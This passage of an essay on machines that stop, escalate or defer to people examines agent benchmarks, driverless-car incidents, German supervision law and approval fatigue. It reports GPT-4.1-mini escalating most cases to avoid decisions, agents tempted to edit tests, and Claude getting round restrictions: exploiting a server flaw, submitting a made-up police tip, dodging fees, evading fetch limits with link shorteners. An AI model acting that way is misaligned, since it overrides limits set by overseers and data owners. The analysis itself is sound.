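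GPT-4.1-mini's behaviour is harder to defend. It would escalate about 80 out of a hundred basic cases to a manager, compared with 17 for an average person. The manager would have to decide most of the cases and could not tell from an escalation which ones were unusual. An agent that escalates nearly everything is avoiding decisions, whatever reasons it gives in each case.

It is harder to tell which individual escalations were warranted. Kawarada and colleagues wanted stories without a single right answer, and they seem to have succeeded, since agreement between people's choices scored 0.11 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One could use this disagreement to check whether an agent is being prudent. An agent that escalates mainly the stories that divided people is probably recognising hard cases, while one that escalates stories people agreed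 on just as often is probably not weighing them at all.

Escalating also has no drawback in this benchmark, because the superior is always available and nothing happens to the customer in the meantime. Neither was true for the medication robot. A model that has learned to escalate in an office, where a day's delay does little harm, might do the same on a ward, where the patient is in pain until somebody answers. To find out, researchers would have to add a waiting time to each story and a fallback for when nobody replies.

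The employee also cannot negotiate, delay or look for a compromise, as Kawarada and colleagues acknowledge. In one version of their example, the feature the customer wants is already the most important item planned for the next major update. The best answer may be to release that update early and give everyone the feature. The customer might stay, and the company would keep its rule against custom features. An agent that thought of this could still only comply, deviate or escalate.

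### Impossible software tasks

Choi and colleagues supplied the alternatives in their dilemmas. In *The Troy Moment*, Zhang (2026) gave software agents seven tasks in which no permitted action could achieve the goal. Each task contained a real bug and a test that no correct repair could pass. An agent could make the test pass by editing it, but the instructions forbade that. The agent therefore faced a small but genuine dilemma between completing the task and obeying the ban. The proper responses are to decline the task, or to report the conflict and let a person decide.

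Zhang ran three models under several conditions. In the basic condition, the agent received no messages about what other agents had done and no claims that it had permission to edit the test. A note told it that the tests were contradictory and that editing them was out of scope, so the experiment didn't measure whether it would notice the problem by itself.

The instructions came in two versions. The strict version declared the tests off limits but did not specify what to do if the task was impossible. The other version, which came from an existing benchmark, told the agent to stop if it found a faulty test. Both versions let the agent choose to escalate to a human, ask for clarification, refuse or stop, among other actions. The table shows how many runs included an escalation:

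| Model | Strict wording, limited tools | Strict wording, full tools | Wording that says to stop, limited tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 6 of 6 | 7 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 7 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3 of 6 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

Claude Fable 5.1 always reported the conflict to a person under the strict wording, and never did when the instructions told it to stop. It apparently took that instruction literally and ended the run. With limited tools, it reported the conflict in 6 of 6 runs under the strict wording and in 0 of 7 when told to stop. If the wording had no effect, all six reports would fall under the strict wording only about once in 1,700 times. The numbers for the other two models are too small to compare.

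The two versions differed in other ways too, but the simplest explanation is that the model followed its instructions. Stopping and escalating both respect the ban on changing the test file, but escalating alerts the person who has to fix the software to the faulty test, while a bare stop may look like a crash or an unfinished job. This difference could be serious for a robot on a ward, so its designers should specify whom it must tell when it stops, and what it must tell them.

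No model edited a test in any of the 46 runs in the basic condition. This is encouraging, but a true rate of 3% would still give about a one in four chance of seeing no edits in 46 runs. The models were also told in the note and the instructions which shortcut was forbidden, whereas agents often have to work this out for themselves.

### Going round a restriction

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended actions that Claude took on real websites and servers during tests and internal use. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and submitted a sensitive form that it should not have. It also got around restrictions to reach data that required an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its tool for fetching web pages.

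Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, adds that the form was for tips to a police department and that Claude had made up the tip. In another case, Claude queried a state agency's database without paying the fee. A Korean summary of the report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), says that Anthropic classes most of the cases as "persistence". In these cases, Claude could not finish the task as given and worked around the restriction instead of stopping.

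Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal, but it has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its new monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Rijo points out that the company gives neither the number of incidents nor the share of runs in which they occurred. Most of the known cases were workarounds, but without those figures we cannot infer from this how often Claude stops when it should.

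These cases are compatible with Zhang's results. Zhang's agents knew exactly which file they must not touch, whereas some of Anthropic's tasks did not clearly state what Claude was allowed to do. Anthropic thinks clearer limits might have prevented some of the failures. It adds that people give agents vague tasks every day, so it also relies on training and on separate programs that block harmful actions.

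When an agent seems to have to either abandon a task or break a rule, it may find a workaround that still breaks the rule but looks to the agent just like a third option. For example, an agent that finds a way around a payment page still hasn't paid the fee. It has broken the rule in a way that nobody had thought to block. A search that checks only listed prohibitions will miss this, just as it will miss the side effects of newly discovered actions.

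The purpose of a restriction is a better guide to whether a workaround is legitimate than its exact wording, and it doesn't matter whether the workaround is clever or completes the task. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues' rescue vehicle can legitimately go round a fire to reach John, because the norm is meant to keep the vehicle out of the fire and the detour does so. A limit on which pages an agent may fetch is meant to keep it away from all other pages, so using a shortened link to reach one of them defeats the limit's purpose, even if no rule mentions shortened links.

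An agent often has to guess the purpose of a restriction, and it has a reason to guess in favour of finishing the task. It also usually lacks the authority to waive a rule that protects somebody else. If a data owner charges a fee, for example, neither the agent nor the user who wants the data can waive it. The agent might legitimately pay with the user's approval, find the same data in a public source, or report that the task can't be done without payment.

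The agent can also ask the owner of the restriction whether the route it has found is acceptable. If the owner refuses, the agent can't use the route, but the owner of a faulty server would at least learn about the flaw.

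## Driverless cars that stop or call for help

A driverless car that stops may block the road and hold up an ambulance, whereas a software agent that stops leaves the file it was editing as it was. Driverless taxis are the largest test of stopping and asking for help outside the laboratory, because they do both in ordinary traffic every day. Waymo, a sister company of Google, gives more than half a million rides a week on city streets (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

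### Two ways of stopping after a collision

Waymo classes its cars as Level 4 on the car industry's scale of automation. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US National Transportation Safety Board, explains what this means. The car does all the driving within a limited area or set of conditions. If something fails, it has to stop safely by itself, because no driver has to take over. (Handing control to a person at the last moment raises problems of its own.)

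A driverless car's fallback is a safe stop, which engineers call a minimal risk condition. The car can brake where it is, pull over to the kerb, or drive on slowly to a better place, and the wrong choice can be disastrous.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet at around 7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

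Cruise explained the cause in a recall report to federal regulators the following month. The software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, and it was designed to move the car out of traffic after a side impact. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay stopped after a similar collision. By then California had suspended the company's permits.

Pulling over usually satisfies two norms, since the car neither hits anyone nor blocks the road. In this case the software incorrectly predicted the effect of pulling over, so the option that looked harmless was the worst one available. The better option was to stay still and call a person. The car had already stopped, so waiting would only have held up traffic, and it could still have pulled over later.

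In January 2026, a Waymo car that had been travelling at 17 miles per hour hit a child in Santa Monica, California. According to the NTSB, it stopped in its lane almost immediately after the impact, and it stayed there while a remote worker called the emergency services. The worker later directed the car to move to the kerb. The child had minor injuries. The comparison with Cruise is not quite fair, because the child got up and walked to the kerb, so nobody was under the car. But the order of events was much safer, because a person was involved before the car moved to the kerb, although the stopped car blocked a lane.

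### The German rules

Germany has written these ways out of dilemmas into law in unusual detail. In 2016 its transport ministry, then known as the BMVI, appointed fourteen experts, including philosophers, lawyers and engineers, to draw up ethical rules for automated driving. BMVI's *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) contains twenty rules. The fifth requires designers to build the technology so that critical situations, including dilemmas, "do not arise in the first place". It suggests, for example, keeping cars to traffic environments they can control, improving sensors and brakes, warning people at risk, and making roads more intelligent. Marcus gives much the same advice, that people should arrange their institutions to prevent moral conflicts.

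The nineteenth rule covers what happens when prevention fails. In an emergency, the car must get itself into a safe condition without human help.

Parliament turned some of these ideas into law in 2021, in section 1e of the Road Traffic Act. The government's explanatory notes to the bill (Bundesregierung, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*, 2021) give the example of an obstacle blocking one lane of a two-lane road with a solid line down the middle. Human drivers check for oncoming traffic and go round it one after another. A driverless car has to obey the traffic rules, so it seems to face a choice between breaking them by crossing the line and waiting until the obstacle is gone.

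The law sets out what the car and its human supervisor must do:

1. If the car could continue only by breaking traffic law, it goes into a minimal risk condition.
2. It proposes possible manoeuvres to the supervisor and sends data for judging them.
3. The supervisor assesses a proposal and decides whether to release it.
4. If the supervisor releases it, the car carries it out by itself.

The supervisor, whom the law calls the *Technische Aufsicht* (technical supervision), must be a human being, because the government feared that an organisation's internal arrangements might interfere with the supervisor's duties. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the car constantly and may look after several cars, as long as each gets the attention it needs.

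Other examples in the notes include a traffic light stuck on red and a crashed vehicle that the car can pass only by driving on the wrong side of the road. In another example, the car drives slowly to the next lay-by so that its passengers can get out there instead of on the hard shoulder.

The supervisor mainly gives the car permission. The car's sensors may show that the opposite lane is clear, but that doesn't give the car the right to use it. According to the Bundesregierung, some proposals would break a rule that applies in general, and the supervisor permits them in the particular situation. The medication robot needed the same kind of authority from its supervisor.

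The supervisor can also tell the car to carry out a manoeuvre. The car must check the manoeuvre and, if it would endanger anyone, refuse it and go into a minimal risk condition. So either the car or the supervisor can block a dangerous manoeuvre. The original bill required supervisors to release a manoeuvre once the car had displayed it and the data allowed them to judge the situation. The parliamentary committee's report, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Verkehr und digitale Infrastruktur* (2021), added an explicit duty to assess the manoeuvre first, and let supervisors release it only if it doesn't endanger traffic safety.

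The committee also tightened the definition of a minimal risk condition. The car must stop in the safest place possible, turn on its hazard lights, and protect its passengers and other people. The government adds in its notes that the car shouldn't normally slam on the brakes but should take the next available stopping place, depending on how serious the problem is.

The sequence is a sensible way to handle a blocked lane, but it doesn't apply to sudden problems that need an answer within moments, which the government says the car must handle alone. It also assumes that stopping is acceptable while the car waits. If the radio link fails, the car has to stop and nobody can release it. The supervisor has to contact the passengers and make sure that the stopped car doesn't become an obstacle, which is hard without a link.

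Some conflicts never reach this stage, because the law allows cars to drive only in approved areas. The government suggests that these areas may have to exclude places where a car can't follow the rules, such as some level crossings without barriers. Excluding a place is a way of declining a task months before the car would have faced it.

### A wrong answer near a school bus

American companies call their version of this help remote assistance, which the NTSB defines as information or advice that a person elsewhere gives to a driverless car. Waymo calls these people fleet response agents, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis. techyes' *Waymo san francisco power outage* reports, citing a company blog post, that they see live and recorded camera views and a three-dimensional map of what the sensors detect. Under the NTSB's definition, the agent doesn't steer, and the car is asking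 rather than deferring because it asks a question, gets an answer and drives on by itself.

A case in Austin, Texas, shows that that distinction may matter little in practice. At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so drivers in both directions had to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped first. Three other vehicles then drove past the bus.

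A Waymo car asked an agent in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out. There was no crash.

The car stopped and then asked for help, but the answer led it to drive on. Stopping was right, and the car could have kept waiting until the bus folded in its stop arms. That would probably have taken a minute or two, and there were no passengers to delay. A wrong "no" was also much worse than a wrong "yes", because it put children at risk, whereas a wrong "yes" would only have prolonged the wait.

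An agent's answer is only evidence, even when it seems to settle the matter. Suppose that in cases like this the car is 95% sure that a bus is loading, and that agents are right 98% of the time (both figures are invented). In 1,000 such cases, the bus is loading in 950, and agents wrongly answer no in 19 of them. It isn't loading in the other 50, and agents rightly answer no in 49. If the car drove on after every no, it would pass a loading bus in 19 of 68 cases, or 28%.

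If the car were only 50% sure to begin with, just 2% of the "no" answers would be wrong. So its software should weigh the answer against what the sensors have already detected, and get a second opinion when the two disagree. The German duty to refuse a dangerous manoeuvre is a safeguard of this kind, but it covers manoeuvres that a supervisor sets, and may not catch a wrong answer to a question of fact.

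Waymo's cars had passed school buses before, and the Austin school district reported at least 19 violations, according to School Bus Fleet. Waymo recalled 3,067 cars in December 2025 to update their software. Koopman points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the update did not fully solve the problem, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* describes another case from 25 March 2026. Human drivers do not set a high standard either, since five other vehicles passed the same bus as the Waymo car on 12 January.

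### Too many questions at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco and at one point affected 130,000 customers. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of Waymo's driverless cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

The cars already had an acceptable option. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where each vehicle stops and then takes its turn. But a car would sometimes request confirmation from a human agent that this was the safest choice. Waymo had introduced these checks "out of an abundance of caution" in its early days, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time, so many cars sent requests that a backlog built up, and the delays made the existing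 congestion worse.

Most of the harm fell on other people. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports from a city hearing that at least three Waymo cars directly hindered the emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the original fire at the power company. The surge in requests also made Waymo slower to answer its hotline for emergency crews.

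Each question may have been reasonable by itself, but the same event prompted all of them. Suppose a company has 20 agents who can each answer 60 questions an hour, or 1,200 in total (these figures are also invented). They can keep up with 1,000 questions an hour. If the number rises to 2,400, the backlog grows by 1,200 every hour, and a car that asks at the end of the first hour waits another hour for an answer. A designer who assumes that an answer always takes a few seconds will conclude that asking has almost no downside, which is wrong when many cars need help at once.

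The cars could have done better by pulling over before asking, so that they didn't block junctions while they waited, and by going back to the four-way stop after a time limit. Waymo eventually paused the service and told its cars to pull over and park, which it could perhaps have done sooner. Its longer-term remedy is to send information about power cuts to the whole fleet, so that the cars can cross dark junctions "more decisively". This seems right, because one fact from the power company can replace thousands of questions. It probably also means that people will check the cars' decisions less often at junctions where human drivers may not be taking turns.

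The German sequence could fail in the same way. If one supervisor looks after many cars and they all stop at once, most will have to wait.

Waymo also reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. Companies rarely publish a count of successes like this, but it would be more useful alongside the number of requests and the number of times a car got stuck. If cars got stuck 70 times, that would be about once for every hundred signals crossed, while 700 times would be about once for every ten.

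### Cars that should have stopped

In the freeway cases of November 2026, by contrast, the cars apparently kept driving when they should have looked for an exit. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that on 5 November, three Waymo cars "entered an active construction closure" on US Route 101. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were running a traffic break on Interstate 280, driving slowly across the lanes to hold everyone back. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

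On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. In a statement quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), a DMV spokesperson called their freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered construction zones where people were working. According to Potter, Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May after similar incidents. It filed a recall report in June describing more than a dozen such incidents and resumed the rides later in the year.

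Better options seem to have existed in both November cases. The cars on Route 101 could have kept out of the closure, and the car on Interstate 280 only had to stay behind the patrol. But if the software failed to recognise the closure and the traffic break, nothing would have prompted it to search for another option or ask anyone. Methods for finding third options or deciding when to ask won't help with a conflict the robot doesn't detect. Stopping is also a worse fallback on a freeway than on a city street, because the traffic behind is moving much faster.

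After that, the regulator and the company, rather than the cars, chose to decline part of the task. Waymo paused driverless freeway rides in all five regions where it offered them, though the order covered only California. The pause matches the Ethics Commission's advice to keep cars to conditions they can control. To return to California's freeways, Waymo has to convince the DMV that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

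The freeway ban makes journeys slower, so some passengers will presumably take the freeway with a human driver instead. Waymo says that the Route 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions, and that its cars crash far less often than human drivers do. If that is true on freeways, the ban could cause more crashes than it prevents.

### What the crash rates cover

The safety record is good. The table shows two comparisons with human drivers, one by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded American research group, and one by Waymo itself. The first comes from TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) and the second from Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026).

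| Comparison | Driverless miles | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS, crashes | About 50 million | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |
| Waymo, crashes causing injury | 271 million | About 0.7 | About 3.8 | 82% lower |

The two rates in the second row follow from Waymo's claim that its cars were in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been. If that is an 82% reduction, human drivers would have had about 1,026 such crashes and Waymo's cars had about 185.

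The average combines very different results from different cities. In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, also warns that data on driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. Still, the gap is too large to dismiss, and both analyses favor Waymo.

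These figures are strong evidence that a car that stops and asks for help can be safer overall than a human driver, but much weaker evidence about how well the stopping and asking work, because they count only crashes. The car that passed the school bus didn't crash, and neither did the three that drove into the closure on Route 101. A car that delays an ambulance for 40 minutes doesn't raise its own crash rate, even if the patient is harmed. Of these Waymo cases, only the collision in Santa Monica would count as a crash, and stopping seems to have worked best there.

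An average over millions of miles also can't show that the cars are safe in a rare situation. Waymo's cars could have an excellent record elsewhere and still endanger people working behind a row of cones, so the DMV's ban is consistent with the company's figures. The more relevant number would be how many closures the cars enter for every hundred they come across.

### Stops that nobody reports

Incident reports are written only when something goes wrong, so they leave out cases where a car stops for a bus, asks about it, gets the right answer and waits. The cameras on the Austin bus's stop arms had the same bias. They photographed vehicles that failed to stop and collected no evidence about those that waited.

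We therefore can't turn the 19 reported violations into a failure rate. If Waymo's cars met 1,900 loading buses over the same period, they illegally passed 1% of them, and if they met 19,000, they illegally passed 0.1%. The agent's wrong answer could likewise be one of ten in a thousand answers or the only one in a million. School Bus Fleet reports that a US Senate investigation has also raised concerns about how companies use remote workers.

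Reports can also leave things out. Cruise did not mention in its first written report to federal regulators that its car had dragged the pedestrian. In 2024 the company admitted submitting a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

German law could eventually provide better figures. Operators have to record how often and when a supervisor releases a manoeuvre, and the authorities may demand the data. The government wants it partly to see whether releases cluster, which might indicate that a car isn't performing well. The records would include the many releases that led to no trouble. But the list of required data mentions releases, not requests, so the records may omit proposals that a supervisor rejected or never answered. To judge whether asking is worthwhile, researchers would need those too, along with how long each car waited and what it blocked while waiting.

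Even a complete log would not show what would have happened if the car had kept going. A company could replay recorded situations in a simulator with the stop removed and count the collisions, but the count would depend on how well the simulator predicts other people's behaviour.

### Do trolley cases matter for cars?

Much of the public debate about driverless cars has focused on whom they should hit. The Moral Machine experiment is the best-known example. Critics think such cases distract from more ordinary failures.

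The Ethics Commission gives them useful evidence, although it took dilemmas seriously. It concedes that cars do not yet have all the information they would need to predict the harm from each possible accident in the way textbook cases assume. It also says that genuine dilemmas depend too much on their details to be standardised in advance. One of its members, Christoph Lütge, discussed its work in a TUM interview, *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, under the headline "Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies".

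The incidents support the critics as well. Cruise's software misclassified a collision, an agent gave a wrong answer about a school bus, a queue of questions grew too long, and several cars drove into a construction zone. Nothing suggests that any of these cars had to choose between two victims, and a better ranking of victims would not have helped.

The other side replies that accidents will still happen, and somebody has to write the software that determines what the car does in them. If it can't stop in time, a car that always brakes in its lane will hit whoever is in front of it, even if swerving would have been harmless, so developers who decline to program a choice are still deciding how the car behaves.

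The BMVI report gives the example of a car on a hillside road with several children playing ahead. A human driver could drive over the cliff or risk killing the children. The commission worries that if software makes that choice, somebody else has decided in advance whether the person in the car should die. It refuses to let cars sacrifice one person to save several others, but it accepts that software might aim to reduce the number of casualties if this lowers the risk for every road user equally. It compares this to vaccination, which is in everyone's interest beforehand even though it will harm a few people whom nobody can yet identify. The members could not agree about cases in which several people are already in danger and the only question is how to save as many as possible.

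German law, as TU Braunschweig (2023) summarises it, requires a car's accident-avoidance system to give human life the highest priority when some harm is unavoidable, and forbids it to weigh lives by personal characteristics. The commission points out that damaging property rather than injuring people is a doubtful choice if the property is a tanker that would spill its oil. It adopted this rule anyway because it was feasible and would reduce harm in most cases.

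The critics are probably right about where most of the engineering effort should go. But the question behind trolley cases, how to divide danger between people, also comes up in ordinary driving. A car that gives a cyclist more room moves closer to an oncoming lorry, and a car that stops in its lane protects the people in front but puts those behind at some risk.

Nobody knows how often a car faces a harder choice. Incident reports describe what the car did but usually omit the manoeuvres its software considered and rejected. German operators also have to record unplanned swerves and lane changes, and those records would be a good place to start looking for such cases.

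## When handing over the decision only shifts responsibility

A machine that faces a hard choice can pass it to a person. This may produce a better decision, or it may only provide someone to blame. Deferring is real if it meets six conditions:

1. The person can answer in time.
2. The person has the information that matters to the choice.
3. The person has the authority to decide and the means to make the decision stick.
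4. The person is likely to judge better than the machine.
5. What the machine does while it waits is acceptable.
6. Someone remains answerable for the outcome, which means that they have to explain it and can change what went wrong.

Reliably meeting one condition does little to make up for often failing another. Suppose a supervisor has a 90% chance of answering in time, and the same chance of having the relevant facts, of judging correctly and of managing to act (invented figures). If these chances are independent, the supervisor prevents a mistake only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). If the chance of answering in time is only 10% and the others stay at 90%, the figure falls to about 7%.

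### Less than a second before impact

Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls the car's speed, but the driver must supervise it constantly. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, reviewed 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot had hit emergency or road maintenance vehicles, and reported that Autopilot gave up control on average less than one second before the first impact (*Autopilot & First Responder Scenes*, 2022).

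Drivers need longer than that. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles on how people take over from automated cars. They cite an analysis of 520 cases that found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, with study averages ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. They measure this time from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate movement of the wheel or brake, so the car may not have begun to slow down by then.

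A car travelling at 65 miles per hour covers about 29 metres a second. A driver who takes 2.72 seconds to react travels 79 metres before braking, then about another 60 metres while braking hard (at 7 metres per second squared). To stop in time, the car would therefore have to hand over control at least 139 metres before the obstacle, which is 4.8 seconds away at that speed. A driver who takes five seconds to react would need about 7.1 seconds. If the car gives only one second's notice, it hits the obstacle before either driver brakes.

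Other makers' cars have this problem too. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes real-vehicle tests in which two cars asked the driver to take over only about half a second before they left their lane.

A much earlier warning would help, but only up to a point. Liang and colleagues found that drivers take over better when they have some time to spare and worse when they have far too much, partly because a very early request can seem like a false alarm. They suggest that the car should predict how long its driver will need to take over and add a margin.

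Taking the wheel is also only the start of regaining control. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected records of 16,446 takeovers on real roads. In 2,031 of the cases they analysed, the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these, the cars came closer to colliding in the five seconds after the system switched off than in the five before. Drivers often take over because a gap is closing, and it goes on closing until the brakes take effect, so this doesn't show that people drive worse than the system. But a handover uses up some of the safety margin, so there has to be enough margin to begin with.

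*Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* mentions researchers who found that drivers could hardly ever regain stable control in certain situations. They recommended that in those cases the car stop by itself without asking the driver.

A Level 2 system is meant to leave the driver in charge throughout, so Tesla could reply that Autopilot had no decision to hand over. Where video existed, the driver could have seen the scene ahead for an average of eight seconds, and NHTSA gives no evidence that Tesla timed the handovers to avoid blame. But in all eleven crashes for which NHTSA had detailed data, the driver's hands were on the wheel and nobody took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact. These drivers had the authority and the means to act, but most apparently weren't paying attention, and a handover in the last second could not restore their attention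 in time.

### Approving without reading

AI agents that write software often stop to ask the user's permission, for example to run a command or read a file. The user is there to answer, has the authority to say no, and usually loses little while the agent waits. Even so, many users barely look at the request.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the permission requests made by Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Most of these commands are probably safe, so the approval rate alone is not alarming. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers, however, one request partway through each session was for a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

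Testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that the check missed. Adding a human reviewer to the check would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to just 89.6%. The testers caught about 5% of the commands that the check missed, well below their overall rate of 13.6%, so those commands seem to be harder for people to catch too.

Anthropic was arguing for replacing these requests with its automatic check, and the testers were not working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful. But they refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Their stake in the project was equally small throughout, so the drop seems to come from habit or fatigue.

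Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) found similar evidence in real projects. In *Habituation at the Gate*, they followed 400 people reviewing code changes proposed by AI agents. Between the first tenth of their reviews and the last tenth, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments per review fell by 22%. The agents' code may have improved over that time, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge, which would justify some of the extra approvals.

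People who carefully check the code an agent writes may not check what the agent does while writing it. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't, so warning people about the risks may not be enough.

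Even a user who reads the whole request may lack the information to decide. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that requests show commands instead of what the commands will do to the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run.

Refusing a request may also fail to enforce the limit the user intended. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) describes a user who turned down several requests, after which the agent carried on by another route. The user couldn't tell whether the new route respected that limit. Repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving, according to the study, so a designer shouldn't treat them as evidence of trust.

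Users do engage with some questions, and they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Plans come up less often than commands, describe the work in ordinary language, and concern what the user wants, which the user knows best. It seems sensible to screen commands automatically and save people's attention for plans.

Anthropic's new system does roughly this, but oddly, if the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user to approve each action. The sessions with the most suspicious actions are therefore reviewed by people, who caught far fewer dangerous commands in the experiment. People may look harder after a series of blocks, but the experiment didn't test that.

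People can supervise an agent without approving each action. The Decoder reports that new users of Claude Code let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions. According to usage data that Wu and colleagues cite, experienced users do this more often but also interrupt the agent more. Someone who watches the work and steps in when it goes wrong may have more control than someone who clicks "yes" to every request.

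### Who gets the blame

People who hand over a decision can escape much of the blame for it, even when handing it over achieves nothing else. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, had groups of four divide 20 points, which they later exchanged for money. The first player could choose a fair split, with 5 points each, or an unfair one that gave 9 points each to the first and second players and 1 point each to the two receivers. In some versions, the first player could instead leave the choice to the second player or to a die. One of the receivers could then give up a point to take away up to seven points from the other players.

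These are the average numbers of points that receivers took away after an unfair split:

| Who chose the unfair split | From the first player | From the second player |
|---|---|---|
| First player, who could have delegated to the second | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| Second player, after the first delegated | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| First player, who could have used the die | 4.64 | 0.35 |
| The die, after the first player delegated | 2.98 | 0.68 |

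First players seem to have expected this, since 17% left the choice to the second player when nobody could punish them and 56% did so when somebody could. Being able to delegate didn't lead to fairer results for the receivers. With punishment possible, they got the unfair split in 38% of groups when the first player had to choose and in 39% when the first player could delegate.

Bartling and Fischbacher's results show that blame tends to fall on whoever chooses last. They don't show that delegating is generally a way to evade responsibility, because the experiment deliberately removed the usual good reasons for delegating. The second player knew no more than the first and profited just as much from the unfair split. When a robot defers, the human who answers chooses last, and the company that built the robot is in the first player's position.

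The first player's punishment fell by about 36% when they left the choice to a die, and by 69% when they left it to a person. If machines are like dice, a company can avoid more blame by having a human decide than by letting its machine decide. But people may see a die and a robot that weighs reasons differently.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and its makers. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. After ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly without understanding the aircraft's situation.

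In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias described what he called the responsibility gap. If a machine learns from experience, its makers may be unable to predict what it will do and its operator may be unable to control it. It then seems unfair to hold any of them responsible. Requiring a human to approve the machine's decisions can close this gap only if that person has the time, information and power to refuse. Otherwise, the person becomes a crumple zone, taking the blame for decisions they couldn't control.

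This is why many people demand *meaningful* human control, a phrase that became common in the debate about autonomous weapons. They object that somebody who presses a button whenever a screen prompts them isn't really in control. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two requirements for meaningful control. The system must respond to the human reasons that matter in the situation, and its behaviour must be traceable to at least one person who understands the system and their own responsibility for it.

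Their account applies to a whole system, including its design, so it doesn't require a person to approve every action. A well-designed emergency brake that acts alone could satisfy it. A coding agent might not satisfy it if its user approves everything without reading it. The six conditions for deferring apply only to a single handover.

### Getting a machine to do what one would rather not say

A person can also shed responsibility by giving a machine a vague instruction. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, report 13 experiments on this. In two of them, people saw the results of ten die rolls and earned more money for higher reports. Some reported the results themselves, while others had a machine do it. These are the approximate shares of people who were honest:

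| How people reported the rolls | Honest |
|---|---|
| They reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| They told the machine what to report for each roll | 75% |
| They chose example data to train the machine | 50% |
| They set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 15% |

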